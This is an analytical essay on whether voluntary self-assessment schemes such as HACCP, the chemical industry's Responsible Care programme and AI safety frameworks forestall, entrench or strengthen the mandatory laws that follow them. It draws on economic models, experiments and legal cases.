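# Do voluntary self-assessment regimes shape the mandatory rules that replace them?

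## What is a voluntary self-assessment regime, and how could it shape a later law?

In a voluntary self-assessment regime, organisations examine the risks of their own activities, by their own or an agreed method, without being legally required to. A chemical company may study how its plants could leak, or a government department may ask how a new database will affect people's privacy. Governments often later turn such a practice, or part of it, into a legal duty, a step called codification. This has happened in environmental protection, privacy, corporate supply chains and, most recently, the development of advanced AI. The voluntary practice could delay the law for years, supply a weak template for it, give legislators the experience to write a better law, or make no difference.

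Food manufacturing offers an example. In the early 1960s the US company Pillsbury worked with NASA on food for the Gemini and Apollo astronauts. At first the team tested finished batches and destroyed one after another. It then examined the production process, identified every point where a hazard could enter, worked out how to control it, and took frequent measurements at those points. According to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, the agency made this approach compulsory for Apollo food, but nothing obliged Pillsbury to use it on groceries. Howard Bauman, the microbiologist who led the company's work, persuaded Pillsbury to do so anyway. In 1971 the company presented the method, now called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP), at a national conference. US regulators required it for low-acid canned food in 1973 and for meat, poultry, seafood and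 juice in the decade after 1993. A 2011 Act extended similar duties to most other food producers.

### Three kinds of regime

Regimes differ in who writes the method. The assessed organisation may write its own, as Pillsbury did. AI developers have also done this since 2023 in their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies on severe risks from their most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these frameworks.

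An industry may instead write one method for all its members. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1984, and *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) traces how it became stricter there. The Canadian trade association adopted six codes of practice in 1986. From 1993, a team of four assessed each plant, with two members from other parts of the industry and two from outside it, including one local resident. The association could expel a company that broke the codes, but had not done so by 1998. The French version of the programme only recommended its codes and let companies report on themselves.

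Third, a public body can write the regime. Since 1993 the European Union has run the voluntary Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS). A firm that joins must review its sites, set up an environmental management system and have both examined by an outside party. In return, it may advertise its participation.

Börkey and Lévêque group single firms with whole industries because both act without the state. For studying codification, it is better to separate them. A legislature that wants to copy individual companies' methods has to choose one or find what they have in common, whereas with an industry code, the industry has already done this on its own terms. Governments and industries also negotiate agreements, especially in Europe. These are best classified by which side drafted the method, though outsiders cannot always tell.

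### Six features for comparing a regime with a law

In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese breaks every regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and a set of consequences. On this account, self-regulation differs from government regulation only in who the regulator is, so the same four components can describe both a voluntary scheme and the law that replaces it.

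Self-assessment needs a slightly longer list: who must assess, what triggers the duty, what the assessment must contain, who judges it, who may see it, and what follows from a bad result or a breach. The trigger is listed separately because it can be narrower or wider than the organisation that carries the duty. In Coglianese's example, a pollution limit may bind a factory but apply to each smokestack separately, or it may apply to the whole site and let the factory offset higher emissions from one smokestack with lower emissions from another. It matters who judges the assessment and who may see it because the assessed organisation usually knows far more about its risks than anyone else.

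*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the US meat and poultry rule of 1996 in enough detail for readers to compare it with Pillsbury's own practice.

| Feature | Pillsbury's practice on its groceries | US meat and poultry rule, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Nobody; the company chose to | Every federally inspected slaughter and processing plant |
| Trigger | The company's own decision, for each product and production line | Processing meat or poultry |
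| Content | Hazards, the points at which to control them, regular measurement | The same, with set limits, corrective action, checks on the plan and extensive records |
| Who judges | The company | The plant, then government inspectors, who do not approve plans in advance |
| Who may see it | The company, unless it chose to share | Inspectors, who may read the plan and all its records |
| Bad result or breach | A matter for the company | An inadequate plan or a contaminated shipment violates the rule |

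The content row changed least, so someone who read only that row would conclude that the government had copied industry practice. Reading only the last row would make the regime look new.

### Management-based regulation

The 1996 rule is an example of management-based regulation, a type of law that recurs throughout the history of codification. It obliges an organisation to plan for and manage a risk but leaves it to choose the measures. Coglianese and Lazer define this type by the stage of production at which the law intervenes. In food safety, technology-based regulation could intervene at the acting stage by specifying the equipment that a plant must install. Performance-based regulation could intervene at the output stage by capping the bacteria in the finished meat. Management-based regulation could intervene at the planning stage by requiring the plant to analyse its own hazards and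 write a plan.

They argue that the planning stage is the natural one to regulate when regulators cannot easily measure the harm and the regulated firms differ too much for one technical fix. The meat industry met both conditions. Inspectors who worked by sight and smell could not detect microbes, and laboratory results often came back after perishable products had shipped. Plants also made products as different as ground beef and meat-topped pizza.

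Coglianese and Lazer then ask what such a law has to compel firms to do. Let *C* be the cost to a firm of making a plan, *M* the firm's gain or loss from carrying it out, and *E(M)* the value of *M* that the firm expects before planning.

- If *E(M)* is greater than *C* and *M* turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any law. This is the theory behind voluntary schemes such as EMAS.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* but *M* would turn out positive, a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts built its Toxics Use Reduction Act on this idea. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must write a plan for using less, but need not follow it. In one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.
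- If *E(M)* is greater than *C* but *M* turns out negative, the firm plans, dislikes what it finds and stops. The law has to compel the action.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* and *M* is negative, the law has to compel both. Coglianese and Lazer think this the most common case and place food safety in it.

In the last three cases, the duty works only if the expected penalty is large enough to change the firm's decision. That penalty depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the sanction.

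A duty to act on plans can also stop firms from planning. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save a firm $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 in expectation, and the firm will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan. A legislature that makes voluntary assessments binding but does not require firms to do them may therefore get fewer assessments.

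Compulsory planning also has problems, chiefly that somebody has to judge the plans. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. Even so, *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the rule took effect, though Coglianese and Lazer warn that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites later studies that link management-based laws to lower toxic air pollution and less foodborne illness. It also classifies the risk-management duties in the EU's AI Act as management-based law.

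### Four possible effects on later law

**Forestalling** is voluntary action that reduces the demand for law and so delays or prevents it. Economists call this preemption, a word that American lawyers use for federal law displacing state law. Some industries have openly aimed at it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that the American Chemistry Council gave avoiding costly government intervention as one reason for creating Responsible Care. Governments can also build forestalling into their own procedures. *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), by the British conservation charity RSPB, describes UK principles of 2010 under which departments could introduce new regulation only after showing that alternatives such as voluntary schemes would not achieve the aim. An industry's hope of avoiding law is evidence of its motive, but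 not evidence that its scheme delayed or prevented a law. Better evidence would be officials dropping a bill that had been advancing and citing the voluntary scheme as their reason, or law coming later in countries with stronger schemes than in otherwise similar countries with weaker ones.

**Entrenchment** occurs when standards set by the regulated organisations are carried into law and are then hard to tighten. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models a market with two firms and a regulator that sets a minimum quality standard. If the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and society is worse off. This firm does offer higher quality than its rival, so entrenchment does not require bad faith or poor performance. Evidence of entrenchment in a real case would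 be that officials dropped a stricter draft in favour of the industry's standard, and that later attempts to tighten the law failed. Similar wording is not enough, since legislators may borrow a standard because it is good. Entrenchment can also happen after a law has passed, through legal endogeneity, in which courts and regulators come to accept organisations' own compliance procedures as the meaning of the law.

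**Strengthening** is the opposite effect, in which voluntary practice leads to a law more demanding or more workable than would otherwise have passed. Evidence of it would be officials using what the voluntary regime produced, such as trained staff, cost figures or a documented failure, to justify or operate stricter duties. HACCP is a small example. After two people died of botulism from canned soup in 1971, the canners' own association petitioned for regulation, and the Food and Drug Administration asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors. Maxwell's *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* identifies a route less favorable to firms. A firm that does a great deal voluntarily lowers the risk of regulation, but it also reveals that it can comply cheaply, which invites stringent enforcement if regulation comes anyway.

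The remaining possibility is that the voluntary regime had **no effect**, and the same law would have passed at the same time without it. Evidence for this would include proof that the drafters worked from another source, or near-identical laws in places where nobody had tried the voluntary practice.

A single regime can have more than one of these effects. It may delay a law by ten years and then determine what the law requires, or it may keep the law's requirements weak even as the law extends them to firms that had never volunteered.

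### The missing comparison

All of these definitions compare the actual law with the law that would have passed without the voluntary practice, which nobody can observe. The history of the 1996 meat rule shows how much this matters. In January 1993, a strain of *E. coli* in hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box began an outbreak that sickened more than 600 people and killed four children. According to NASA's history, the meat and poultry industries then lobbied for regulation to win back their customers.

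Murano, Cross and Riggs (2018), in *The outbreak that changed meat and poultry inspection systems worldwide*, give the agency the central role instead. Russell Cross then ran the federal meat inspection service, which by November 1992, before the outbreak, had a plan that included a task force on HACCP. When the new agriculture secretary asked how many plants already used HACCP voluntarily on raw products, the answer was no more than 300 out of over 7,000. Cross recommended making HACCP compulsory. Much of this account rests on Cross's recollections, and he may overrate the agency's part. The trade magazine Food Quality & Safety gives another origin, an expert panel convened in 1980 that recommended HACCP for all food processors.

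An expert panel, an agency plan and four deaths might have led to the same rule even if no meat plant had ever tried HACCP. But Pillsbury still mattered, because the panel endorsed the principles the company had presented in 1971. Voluntary practice most plausibly supplied the method, while the outbreak determined when it became mandatory. Low take-up among meat plants did not hold back the law and probably strengthened the case for making HACCP mandatory.

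When a law is management-based, its resemblance to an earlier voluntary regime is especially weak evidence that the regime shaped it. If regulators choose this form whenever harm is hard to measure and firms are diverse, their laws will tend to look like voluntary practice whether or not they have studied any. Coglianese and Lazer note that the uses of management-based regulation in different fields seem to have arisen independently. Research on how policies spread between governments has met the same difficulty. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008) shows that governments acting independently could have produced much of the accepted evidence for diffusion. Bennett's *Understanding ripple effects* (1997) considers explanations in which data protection laws are by-products of a growing state or of democratisation.

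An expected law can also shape the voluntary practice that precedes it. Börkey and Lévêque argue that Canada's Responsible Care was strict because the industry there faced the threat of legislation, boycotts and local pressure, and that the French version was lax because the industry faced no such threat. If a strict law then follows a strict scheme, the same public anger may have produced both.

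Counting cases is also difficult because some laws derive from others. The 1996 rule required countries that sold meat to the United States to have an equivalent system, and most of them mandated HACCP. Their laws are not independent evidence about voluntary practice, because they depend on the American one. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, treat this interdependence as the defining feature of policy diffusion. Any collection of codified practices also leaves out the regimes that forestalled any law, so it will make forestalling look rarer than it is.

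Dated drafts, officials' stated reasons and comparisons between similar jurisdictions can help show whether a voluntary regime shaped a later law. If the law reproduces an arbitrary number or a peculiar term from an industry code, its drafter has very probably read the code. A requirement to list hazards is weaker evidence, because any competent drafter would include one. The absence of borrowed details is also weak evidence that a code had no influence. An adviser at the Food and Drug Administration described the 2011 food safety Act as mandating "HACCP on steroids", although the Act calls its new duties "Hazard Analysis and Risk-Based Preventive Controls" instead of HACCP.

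## Does voluntary action reduce the demand for law?

A law usually needs somebody to campaign for it, and campaigning takes money and time. Citizens who want a factory to emit less have to learn what it emits, organise themselves and persuade legislators, often against companies with professional lobbyists. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model in which companies can forestall a law through voluntary action because campaigning takes this money and time. In competing models, voluntary action weakens the law, leads to a stricter one or delays it, so the effect depends largely on how citizens and officials actually respond when companies volunteer.

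### The smallest cut that stops a campaign

In the model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the cut and then decide whether to pay the cost of entering politics, where they would compete with the firms for influence over the law. The firms foresee this, so they look for the smallest voluntary cut that makes entering politics not worth the cost to citizens.

Suppose a law would cut pollution by 10 units, each worth 1 to citizens, and lobbying for it would cost them 4. Campaigning would then leave them 6 better off. If the firms voluntarily cut 6 units, the law would add only 4 more, which is no more than lobbying costs, so citizens have nothing to gain from a campaign. They are as well off as if they had campaigned and won the law, while the firms avoid cutting the other 4 units and fighting a campaign. The firms deter citizens by making them better off,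 whereas a company normally deters a rival from entering its market by making entry less rewarding.

Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are counted. In the example, the air is still 4 units dirtier than it would be under the law, and the two outcomes are equal only because citizens save 4 on lobbying. A resident who would never have joined the campaign loses some of the benefit of cleaner air without saving anything.

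Citizens may also settle for a smaller cut, such as 3, which leaves them 3 worse off than if they had campaigned. They might accept it because they overestimate what the firms have done or underestimate what a law would do. But a small cut that ends a campaign does not prove that anyone misled them. If campaigns succeed only seven times in ten, and a failed one leaves citizens with nothing, then campaigning is worth 7 minus 4 on average, or 3, so citizens do just as well by accepting the cut.

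How much the firms must offer depends on how much it costs citizens to organise. If lobbying cost 1, the firms would have to cut 9 units. If it cost 10, they would not have to cut anything. Firms should therefore volunteer more where environmental groups are strong. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with data on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases. This is decent evidence for half of the theory, that firms respond to the threat of law, but weaker evidence on whether the reductions then kept any law from passing. Membership may also be correlated with other pressures on firms, such as greener customers.

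The example also assumes that the cut lasts. A firm that has installed a filter will probably leave it in place, but a promise to run it every night is easier to drop once the campaign ends, especially if restarting a campaign costs more than keeping one going.

### When a leading firm moves first

The firms in the example all want the same thing, which is no law. Firms with different costs or products may want different laws.

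The two-firm model of Lutz and colleagues, in which a leader's early commitment to a quality level induces the regulator to set a weaker standard, depends on such a difference. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), an earlier version of the work, explains why the leader would want a weaker standard. A minimum standard pushes both firms to raise their quality. Their products become more alike, so they compete harder on price, and their profits fall even though society as a whole gains. A low standard keeps the rival's product well below the leader's. If the leader fixes its quality before the regulator acts, a stricter standard can no longer raise that quality, so the regulator has less reason to be strict. Lutz and colleagues therefore warn against long delays between a statute that orders a new standard and the date the standard takes effect,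 since a leader can use the time to commit to a quality level.

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, gets the opposite result by changing what the government knows. Two firms can use a dirty technology or a clean one that costs more. Both firms know how much more, but the government does not. One firm, the leader, can run the clean technology more cheaply than its rival. The government would like to require the clean technology if the extra cost is low and leave the firms alone if it is high. Initially, it thinks a high cost is likely enough that it imposes no requirement.

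To convince the government that compliance is cheap, the leading firm can adopt the clean technology before it has to and accept lower profits for a while as proof. An announcement alone would not be convincing, because the government knows the firm would gain from the law whether or not the claim was true.

One of Denicolò's numerical examples shows the incentives. The leader's extra cost per unit is either zero or an eighth of the highest price any customer would pay. The rival's extra cost exceeds the leader's by a quarter of that price. If each firm's profit is 100 when both use the dirty technology, the other profits are as follows.

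| | Clean technology is cheap | Clean technology is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if it volunteers alone | 100 | 56 |
| Leader, under a law | 156 | 127 |
| Rival, under a law | 25 | 14 |

The law raises the leader's profit in both columns because it hurts the rival much more than the leader. If the clean technology is cheap, volunteering costs the leader nothing in this example, so it volunteers. If the technology is expensive, the leader gives up 44 before the law to gain 27 after it. That pays only if the period under the law counts for about 1.65 times as much as the period before, for instance because the law will last much longer than the wait for it. Below that ratio, only a low-cost leader volunteers, so the government can infer from volunteering that the technology is cheap, and it passes the law.

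Above the ratio, a high-cost leader has reason to bluff by volunteering. Suppose the government initially sees a 20% chance that compliance is cheap and will legislate only if that chance exceeds 50%. Among 100 such industries, the 20 low-cost leaders volunteer. If 20 of the 80 high-cost leaders also volunteer, a government that sees a leader volunteer puts the chance that compliance is cheap at 50%. In equilibrium it legislates some of the time, and some of the resulting laws cost more than they are worth.

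This requires that the leader profits from the law, that the law is worth having only when compliance is cheap, that the government would not have acted anyway, and that the leader cares enough about later profits. Denicolò calls these conditions restrictive and offers signalling as a complement to forestalling. He adds a variant in which the leader has no rival yet and acts voluntarily to bring on a law whose costs will keep a newcomer out. The leader would rather bear those costs as a monopolist than share the market.

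Two real cases resemble the model. In 1992 California's Air Resources Board introduced gasoline rules that were likely to make refining much more expensive. The refiners' association strongly opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the board to consider it as the basis for the standards due in 1996. The tighter rules made the industry more concentrated, which suggests that Arco gained at its competitors' expense. Similarly, DuPont broke with an alliance of chlorofluorocarbon producers in the mid-1980s and began to lobby for tighter limits on these refrigerants and propellants, which damage the ozone layer. DuPont held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power when the limits came.

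When a law follows voluntary action, the firm may have been signalling, but it may also have tried to forestall the law and failed, or succeeded in softening it. Arco and DuPont's lobbying points to signalling, because both asked for a law, and a firm trying to forestall one would prefer no law at all. Arco's request also shows that a stricter law can suit one firm very well, so the same episode can involve both strengthening and entrenchment.

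Some companies may avoid signaling that their costs are low, because the signal can also lead to stringent enforcement. 3BL Media's *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are "Green?"* quotes Lyon and Maxwell as saying that such companies can "blend in with the rest of the industry" and keep their chance of lenient treatment. Voluntary action therefore understates how much some firms could do.

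Firms also volunteer for reasons that have nothing to do with government, mainly because some customers will pay more for a cleaner product. Denicolò finds this explanation unconvincing for changes inside a factory or for materials that one company sells to another, since the public never sees either. Where the explanation does hold, the voluntary practice may have no effect on the law, because firms weren't trying to influence it.

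### When the firm and the regulator wait for each other

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, leave out hidden costs and focus on timing. Their regulator and firm both prefer self-regulation to law, because a law imposes inspection and paperwork costs on both, but the firm would most like to do nothing. The regulator would wait if it were sure the firm was about to act, but the firm would not act if it were sure the regulator would wait. In the only stable outcome, neither can predict when the other will act, and each acts at a rate that leaves the other just willing to wait.

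Those rates follow from the pay-offs. Let *s* be the yearly value of self-regulation to the regulator, *q* the extra yearly cost to the regulator of running a law, *c* the firm's yearly cost of self-regulating, *k* the extra yearly cost of a law to the firm, and *r* the discount rate. The regulator can legislate now and get *s* − *q* a year, or wait for the firm to self-regulate and then get *s* a year. It is indifferent between the two when the firm self-regulates at the rate *r*(*s* − *q*)/*q*. The firm is indifferent between self-regulating now and waiting when the regulator legislates at the rate *rc*/*k*.

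If *s* is 10, *q* is 2, *c* is 4, *k* is 2 and *r* is 5%, the firm self-regulates at a rate of 0.2 a year and the regulator steps in at a rate of 0.1. One of them acts after 3.3 years on average, and a law results one time in three. If *q* rises to 5, making the law more expensive to run, the regulator has more reason to wait, so the firm can take its time. The firm's rate drops to 0.05, the average wait doubles to 6.7 years, and a law results two times in three.

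Egorov and Harstad find that a law becomes more likely as the cost of administering it rises, a result they call perverse. The delay also cancels out everything self-regulation was supposed to save, so on average the regulator does no better than if it had legislated on the first day.

When no regulator is active, firms self-regulate to prevent or end boycotts, which helps activists and hurts firms. When a regulator is active, the option to self-regulate helps firms and hurts activists, who wait longer for a change that the regulator would otherwise have imposed at once. Historical cases vary, as the theory suggests they would. In 1995 Shell abandoned its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage facility, after two months of protests during which sales at its German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%. Nestlé faced years of boycotts over its marketing of infant formula but made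 no credible voluntary change. Governments acted instead, and India effectively banned the company's promotions in 2003.

Egorov and Harstad discuss two models of the politics. In David Baron's, a firm voluntarily does just enough that the government would hit gridlock if it tried to require more. In Lyon and Salant's, activists force individual firms to clean up, and those firms then want the law to bind their competitors as well. The second model can explain an ally like Arco without signalling, because an early mover may simply dislike being the only one to pay.

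Egorov and Harstad generously assume that the regulator values self-regulation as highly as a law, apart from the cost of administration. If a firm delivers only half of what it promises, waiting for it to volunteer is a much worse policy than their model implies.

### How voters, activists and officials respond

Companies can forestall a law by volunteering only if people then want the law less. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether they do, using experiments with samples of environmental activists, the general public and government officials. The experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks. Respondents considered voluntary programmes that differed in how many of an industry's companies took part (breadth) and how much those companies did (depth).

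Relatively modest programmes reduced support for much stricter government rules in all three groups, even among the activists, whom one would expect to be the hardest to satisfy. Malhotra and colleagues studied the activists with the help of Audubon, an American bird conservation society. The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined.

An industry that wanted to avoid a law as cheaply as possible would therefore sign up every company to a modest programme and put less effort into helping its best members do more. Signing up every company is a task for a trade association, so a single conscientious firm seems less important, at least for forestalling a law.

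A regulation achieves less once firms have already made part of the cut voluntarily, so some fall in support for it is reasonable. Whether the fall was too large depends on how much the respondents thought the regulation would add. The results therefore do not quite show that the activists were settling for a cut of 3 when they could have had 6.

The finding about officials may matter more than those about activists and voters, because a government can shelve a bill without telling voters, even if most of them still favour it.

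There are good reasons to treat these results cautiously. The cases were hypothetical, and respondents knew how many firms had joined and how much each was doing. Real citizens rarely know either, although a government can find out, as Germany did when it surveyed companies about their supply-chain checks. In a real dispute, people would also hear from campaigners who thought the programme a sham and see news reports when a member's plant leaked. We also can't tell from weaker support in a survey who would have stopped writing to their legislator.

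Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found instead that an announced change in corporate practice can increase public support for a law requiring that practice. Their two studies looked at practices that people disagree about politically, such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. When companies adopt such a practice, people might decide that the problem is already being handled, or that a problem companies take seriously deserves a law. The effect on support differed with respondents' political orientation. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when arguing for a law.

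The two papers may be compatible. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules more stringent than the voluntary programme, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make the voluntary practice itself compulsory. If both results hold up, voluntary action makes it easier to pass a law at the level companies have already reached and harder to pass a stricter one. A count of laws would then show regulation getting stronger, even though the laws might only entrench existing practice. This is a conjecture, since the studies also differ in the issues they covered and in what respondents learned about the companies. An experiment that put both kinds of law to the same people would test it better.

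Dana and Nadler also mention that many American activists now target companies because federal legislation is slow and easily blocked. If activists turn to companies on issues where Congress was never going to act, voluntary programmes will often exist where laws do not, and the historical record will seem to show that the programmes forestalled legislation.

### Responsible Care: a broad programme with weak enforcement

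In the experiments, voluntary programmes weakened support for a law most when the whole industry joined. The American version of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, shows that broad participation can be a poor guide to what members do. According to Lenox, the American trade association started it in 1989 in response to negative public opinion of the industry. Five years earlier, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Nash compared the codes of several American trade associations and found that associations took on the role of regulating their members' environmental practices only in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

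Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, lists several aims for the programme: fewer accidents, less pollution, more credibility for the industry, and a role for local communities in its decisions. But if the public comes to trust chemical companies, every one of them benefits, including those that have spent nothing on safety. Cunningham counts such collective action problems among the programme's weaknesses. Lenox adds adverse selection, the tendency of a scheme to attract the wrong members, since a company with a poor record has more to gain from the programme's good name than a company with a clean one.

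Unlike the Canadian programme, with its visiting teams of assessors, the American one had no third-party certification before 2002 and no penalties for members that performed badly. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that its members reduced their pollution no faster than comparable non-members and, if anything, more slowly. They concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful industry programme, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

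Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the research covered a sample of 1,500 chemical companies and took account of the size of their plants and the products they made (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). These adjustments help, but companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways that the data could not capture. For example, some may have joined because they already expected trouble with their emissions. The study is therefore stronger evidence that membership was a poor guide to performance than that the programme made companies perform worse. A manager at Georgia-Pacific, a member, still defended the programme and told the newspaper that the company believed in its goals, which does not contradict the finding.

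It is harder to establish whether Responsible Care held back any law. The association wanted to avoid costly regulation, but Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, only a year after the programme began. The amendments might have been stricter without the programme, but as with the meat rule, there is no comparison case to show this. Denicolò reports that Lutz and colleagues found some firms had gone beyond the existing rules before Congress passed these amendments. The researchers could not tell whether the firms hoped to influence the new standard or were just preparing for it.

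The programme eventually got outside checks, and its critics seem to have helped improve it. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report crediting his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. According to King, effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

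If King is right about the threat of regulation, voluntary action that forestalls a law tends to become less useful to the public, because it weakens the threat that motivated it. In the worked example, firms cut 6 units because citizens were ready to campaign for a law. Once citizens hear that the whole industry has joined and lose interest in a law, the firms have less reason to cut all 6, and without outside checks citizens may not notice if the cut shrinks to 3.

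## How do an industry's own practices become the legal standard?

An industry that cannot prevent a law may still supply much of what the law requires. Courts may accept a company's existing procedures as proof that it obeyed a vague statute. A legislature may write an outside standard into a statute, making compliance either a duty or a defence. A government may also keep the industry's own standard-setting body and give its rules the force of law. Any of these can entrench the industry's practices, though some let a public official tighten the standard later and others leave nobody clearly in charge of it.

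### Courts that accept company procedures

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, but leaves much of what they must do to comply unspecified. Employers filled part of the gap with internal grievance procedures, which let employees complain to the company before, or instead of, going to court. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) traces how these procedures gained legal significance. It compares advice in personnel and legal journals, survey data on when several hundred organisations adopted the procedures, and federal court opinions.

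Personnel specialists told employers that a grievance procedure would protect them from lawsuits, although courts had so far given little reason to think so. Employers adopted the procedures in growing numbers. Judges then began to treat a procedure as a sign that an employer had behaved fairly, which made the advice true. Edelman and colleagues called this legal endogeneity, because part of the law's meaning came from the organisations it regulated.

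The Supreme Court's sexual harassment cases show how employers' grievance procedures became part of a legal standard. In 1986 a bank argued that it was not liable for a supervisor's harassment because the employee had never used its grievance procedure. The Court disagreed, noting that the procedure apparently required her to complain first to the supervisor himself, but added that a better procedure would have made the bank's argument much stronger. In two 1998 decisions, the Court turned that argument into a formal defence. An employer can now escape liability for some harassment by supervisors if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct the harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedure.

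Judges still examined the procedures, at least sometimes. The city of Boca Raton lost one of the 1998 cases partly because it had never circulated its harassment policy among its lifeguards. The 1999 study is good evidence about the order of events, but the order alone doesn't show that the courts were wrong. A judge who rewards a working procedure gives other employers a reason to build one. Rewarding a procedure does harm when the judge checks only that it exists. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) reports that Edelman's later work found many empty procedures, including toothless policies, ineffectual training and diversity offices with no power.

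*Let's Talk* (2019), a review of that later work, identifies three conditions that contribute to legal endogeneity: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. Management-based laws suit harms that are hard to measure, so they often lack a clear measure of outcomes. That leaves judges and inspectors with little to look at except the paperwork.

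Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way, drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products, and on product demonstrations, webinars and industry literature. Privacy law contains terms such as "privacy by design" that tell companies little about what to build. Compliance staff, lawyers and software vendors therefore decide what the terms mean in practice, and Waldman found that these people often interpret them as instructions for avoiding lawsuits and investigations. Companies respond with policies, training, audits and paper trails. Where the law is clear, it often requires a process, and software can produce records of that process whether or not anyone thought carefully about privacy. In Waldman's account, judges and regulators come to accept the records as compliance, and legislators copy the procedures into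 new statutes.

Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) lists impact assessments among the procedures that Waldman considers symbolic. If Waldman is right, a law that makes assessments compulsory may mostly produce more documents. The privacy lawyer Al Gidari told Axios that saying assessments aren't working was "a false conclusion". Interviews with compliance staff can't settle this disagreement. That would require comparing what happens to people's data at companies that assess carefully, carelessly and not at all. Courts had also had little time to defer to anything under the newest laws when Waldman wrote, since the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018 and California's privacy Act in 2020. The early steps of the argument therefore have better support than the last one.

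There is some evidence that legislators have adopted the model. Waldman's later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, notes that most recent American privacy bills look roughly alike, even in states with opposed politics. They add individual rights and internal compliance structures to the older system of privacy notices and consent buttons. Company practice could have produced this pattern, but so could legislators copying Europe and California.

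Company practice can acquire legal force without a statute. In a negligence case, a court has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can look at what other companies do. Courts already treat industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, and Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, expects them to use voluntary AI standards in the same way. Following an industry standard also tends to help a company that faces punitive damages, but judges have denied that help to manufacturers that met the standard while resisting safer designs to save money or hiding a known danger. Courts have also long been able to find a whole industry careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, although tug owners did not generally supply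 them.

### Statutes that refer to outside standards

Legislatures can also write a voluntary standard into law by citing it. Recent American state laws on AI often cite the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. NIST is a federal agency, so a statute that cites its framework is not simply adopting what companies already do, although industry commented extensively on the framework as it was written. However, many of the statutes also accept any other "recognised" framework, and an industry could write one of those.

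The reference can carry very different legal weight, as the laws and bills in Fryc's survey show.

| What the law does with the standard | Example | Position of a company that ignores the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Requires disclosure | California's law on frontier AI | It must reveal this publicly |
| Requires the company to consider it | Montana's law on AI in critical infrastructure | It breaks the law |
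| Requires alignment with it | Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since replaced | It breaks the law |
| Offers a defence | Texas's AI Act | It breaks no rule but loses a possible defence |
| Presumes that those who follow it comply | A Washington bill, HB 2157 | It must show compliance in some other way |

Montana's duty is lighter than Colorado's was because a company that has considered a standard may still depart from it. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further than Texas by protecting companies from product liability lawsuits, in which an injured person sues over a defective product. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practice and send the state's attorney general a data sheet on the system's intended uses, training data, known risks and test results. This kind of protection, called a safe harbour, can persuade companies to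 do work that the law doesn't demand, but an injured person may lose a claim as a result.

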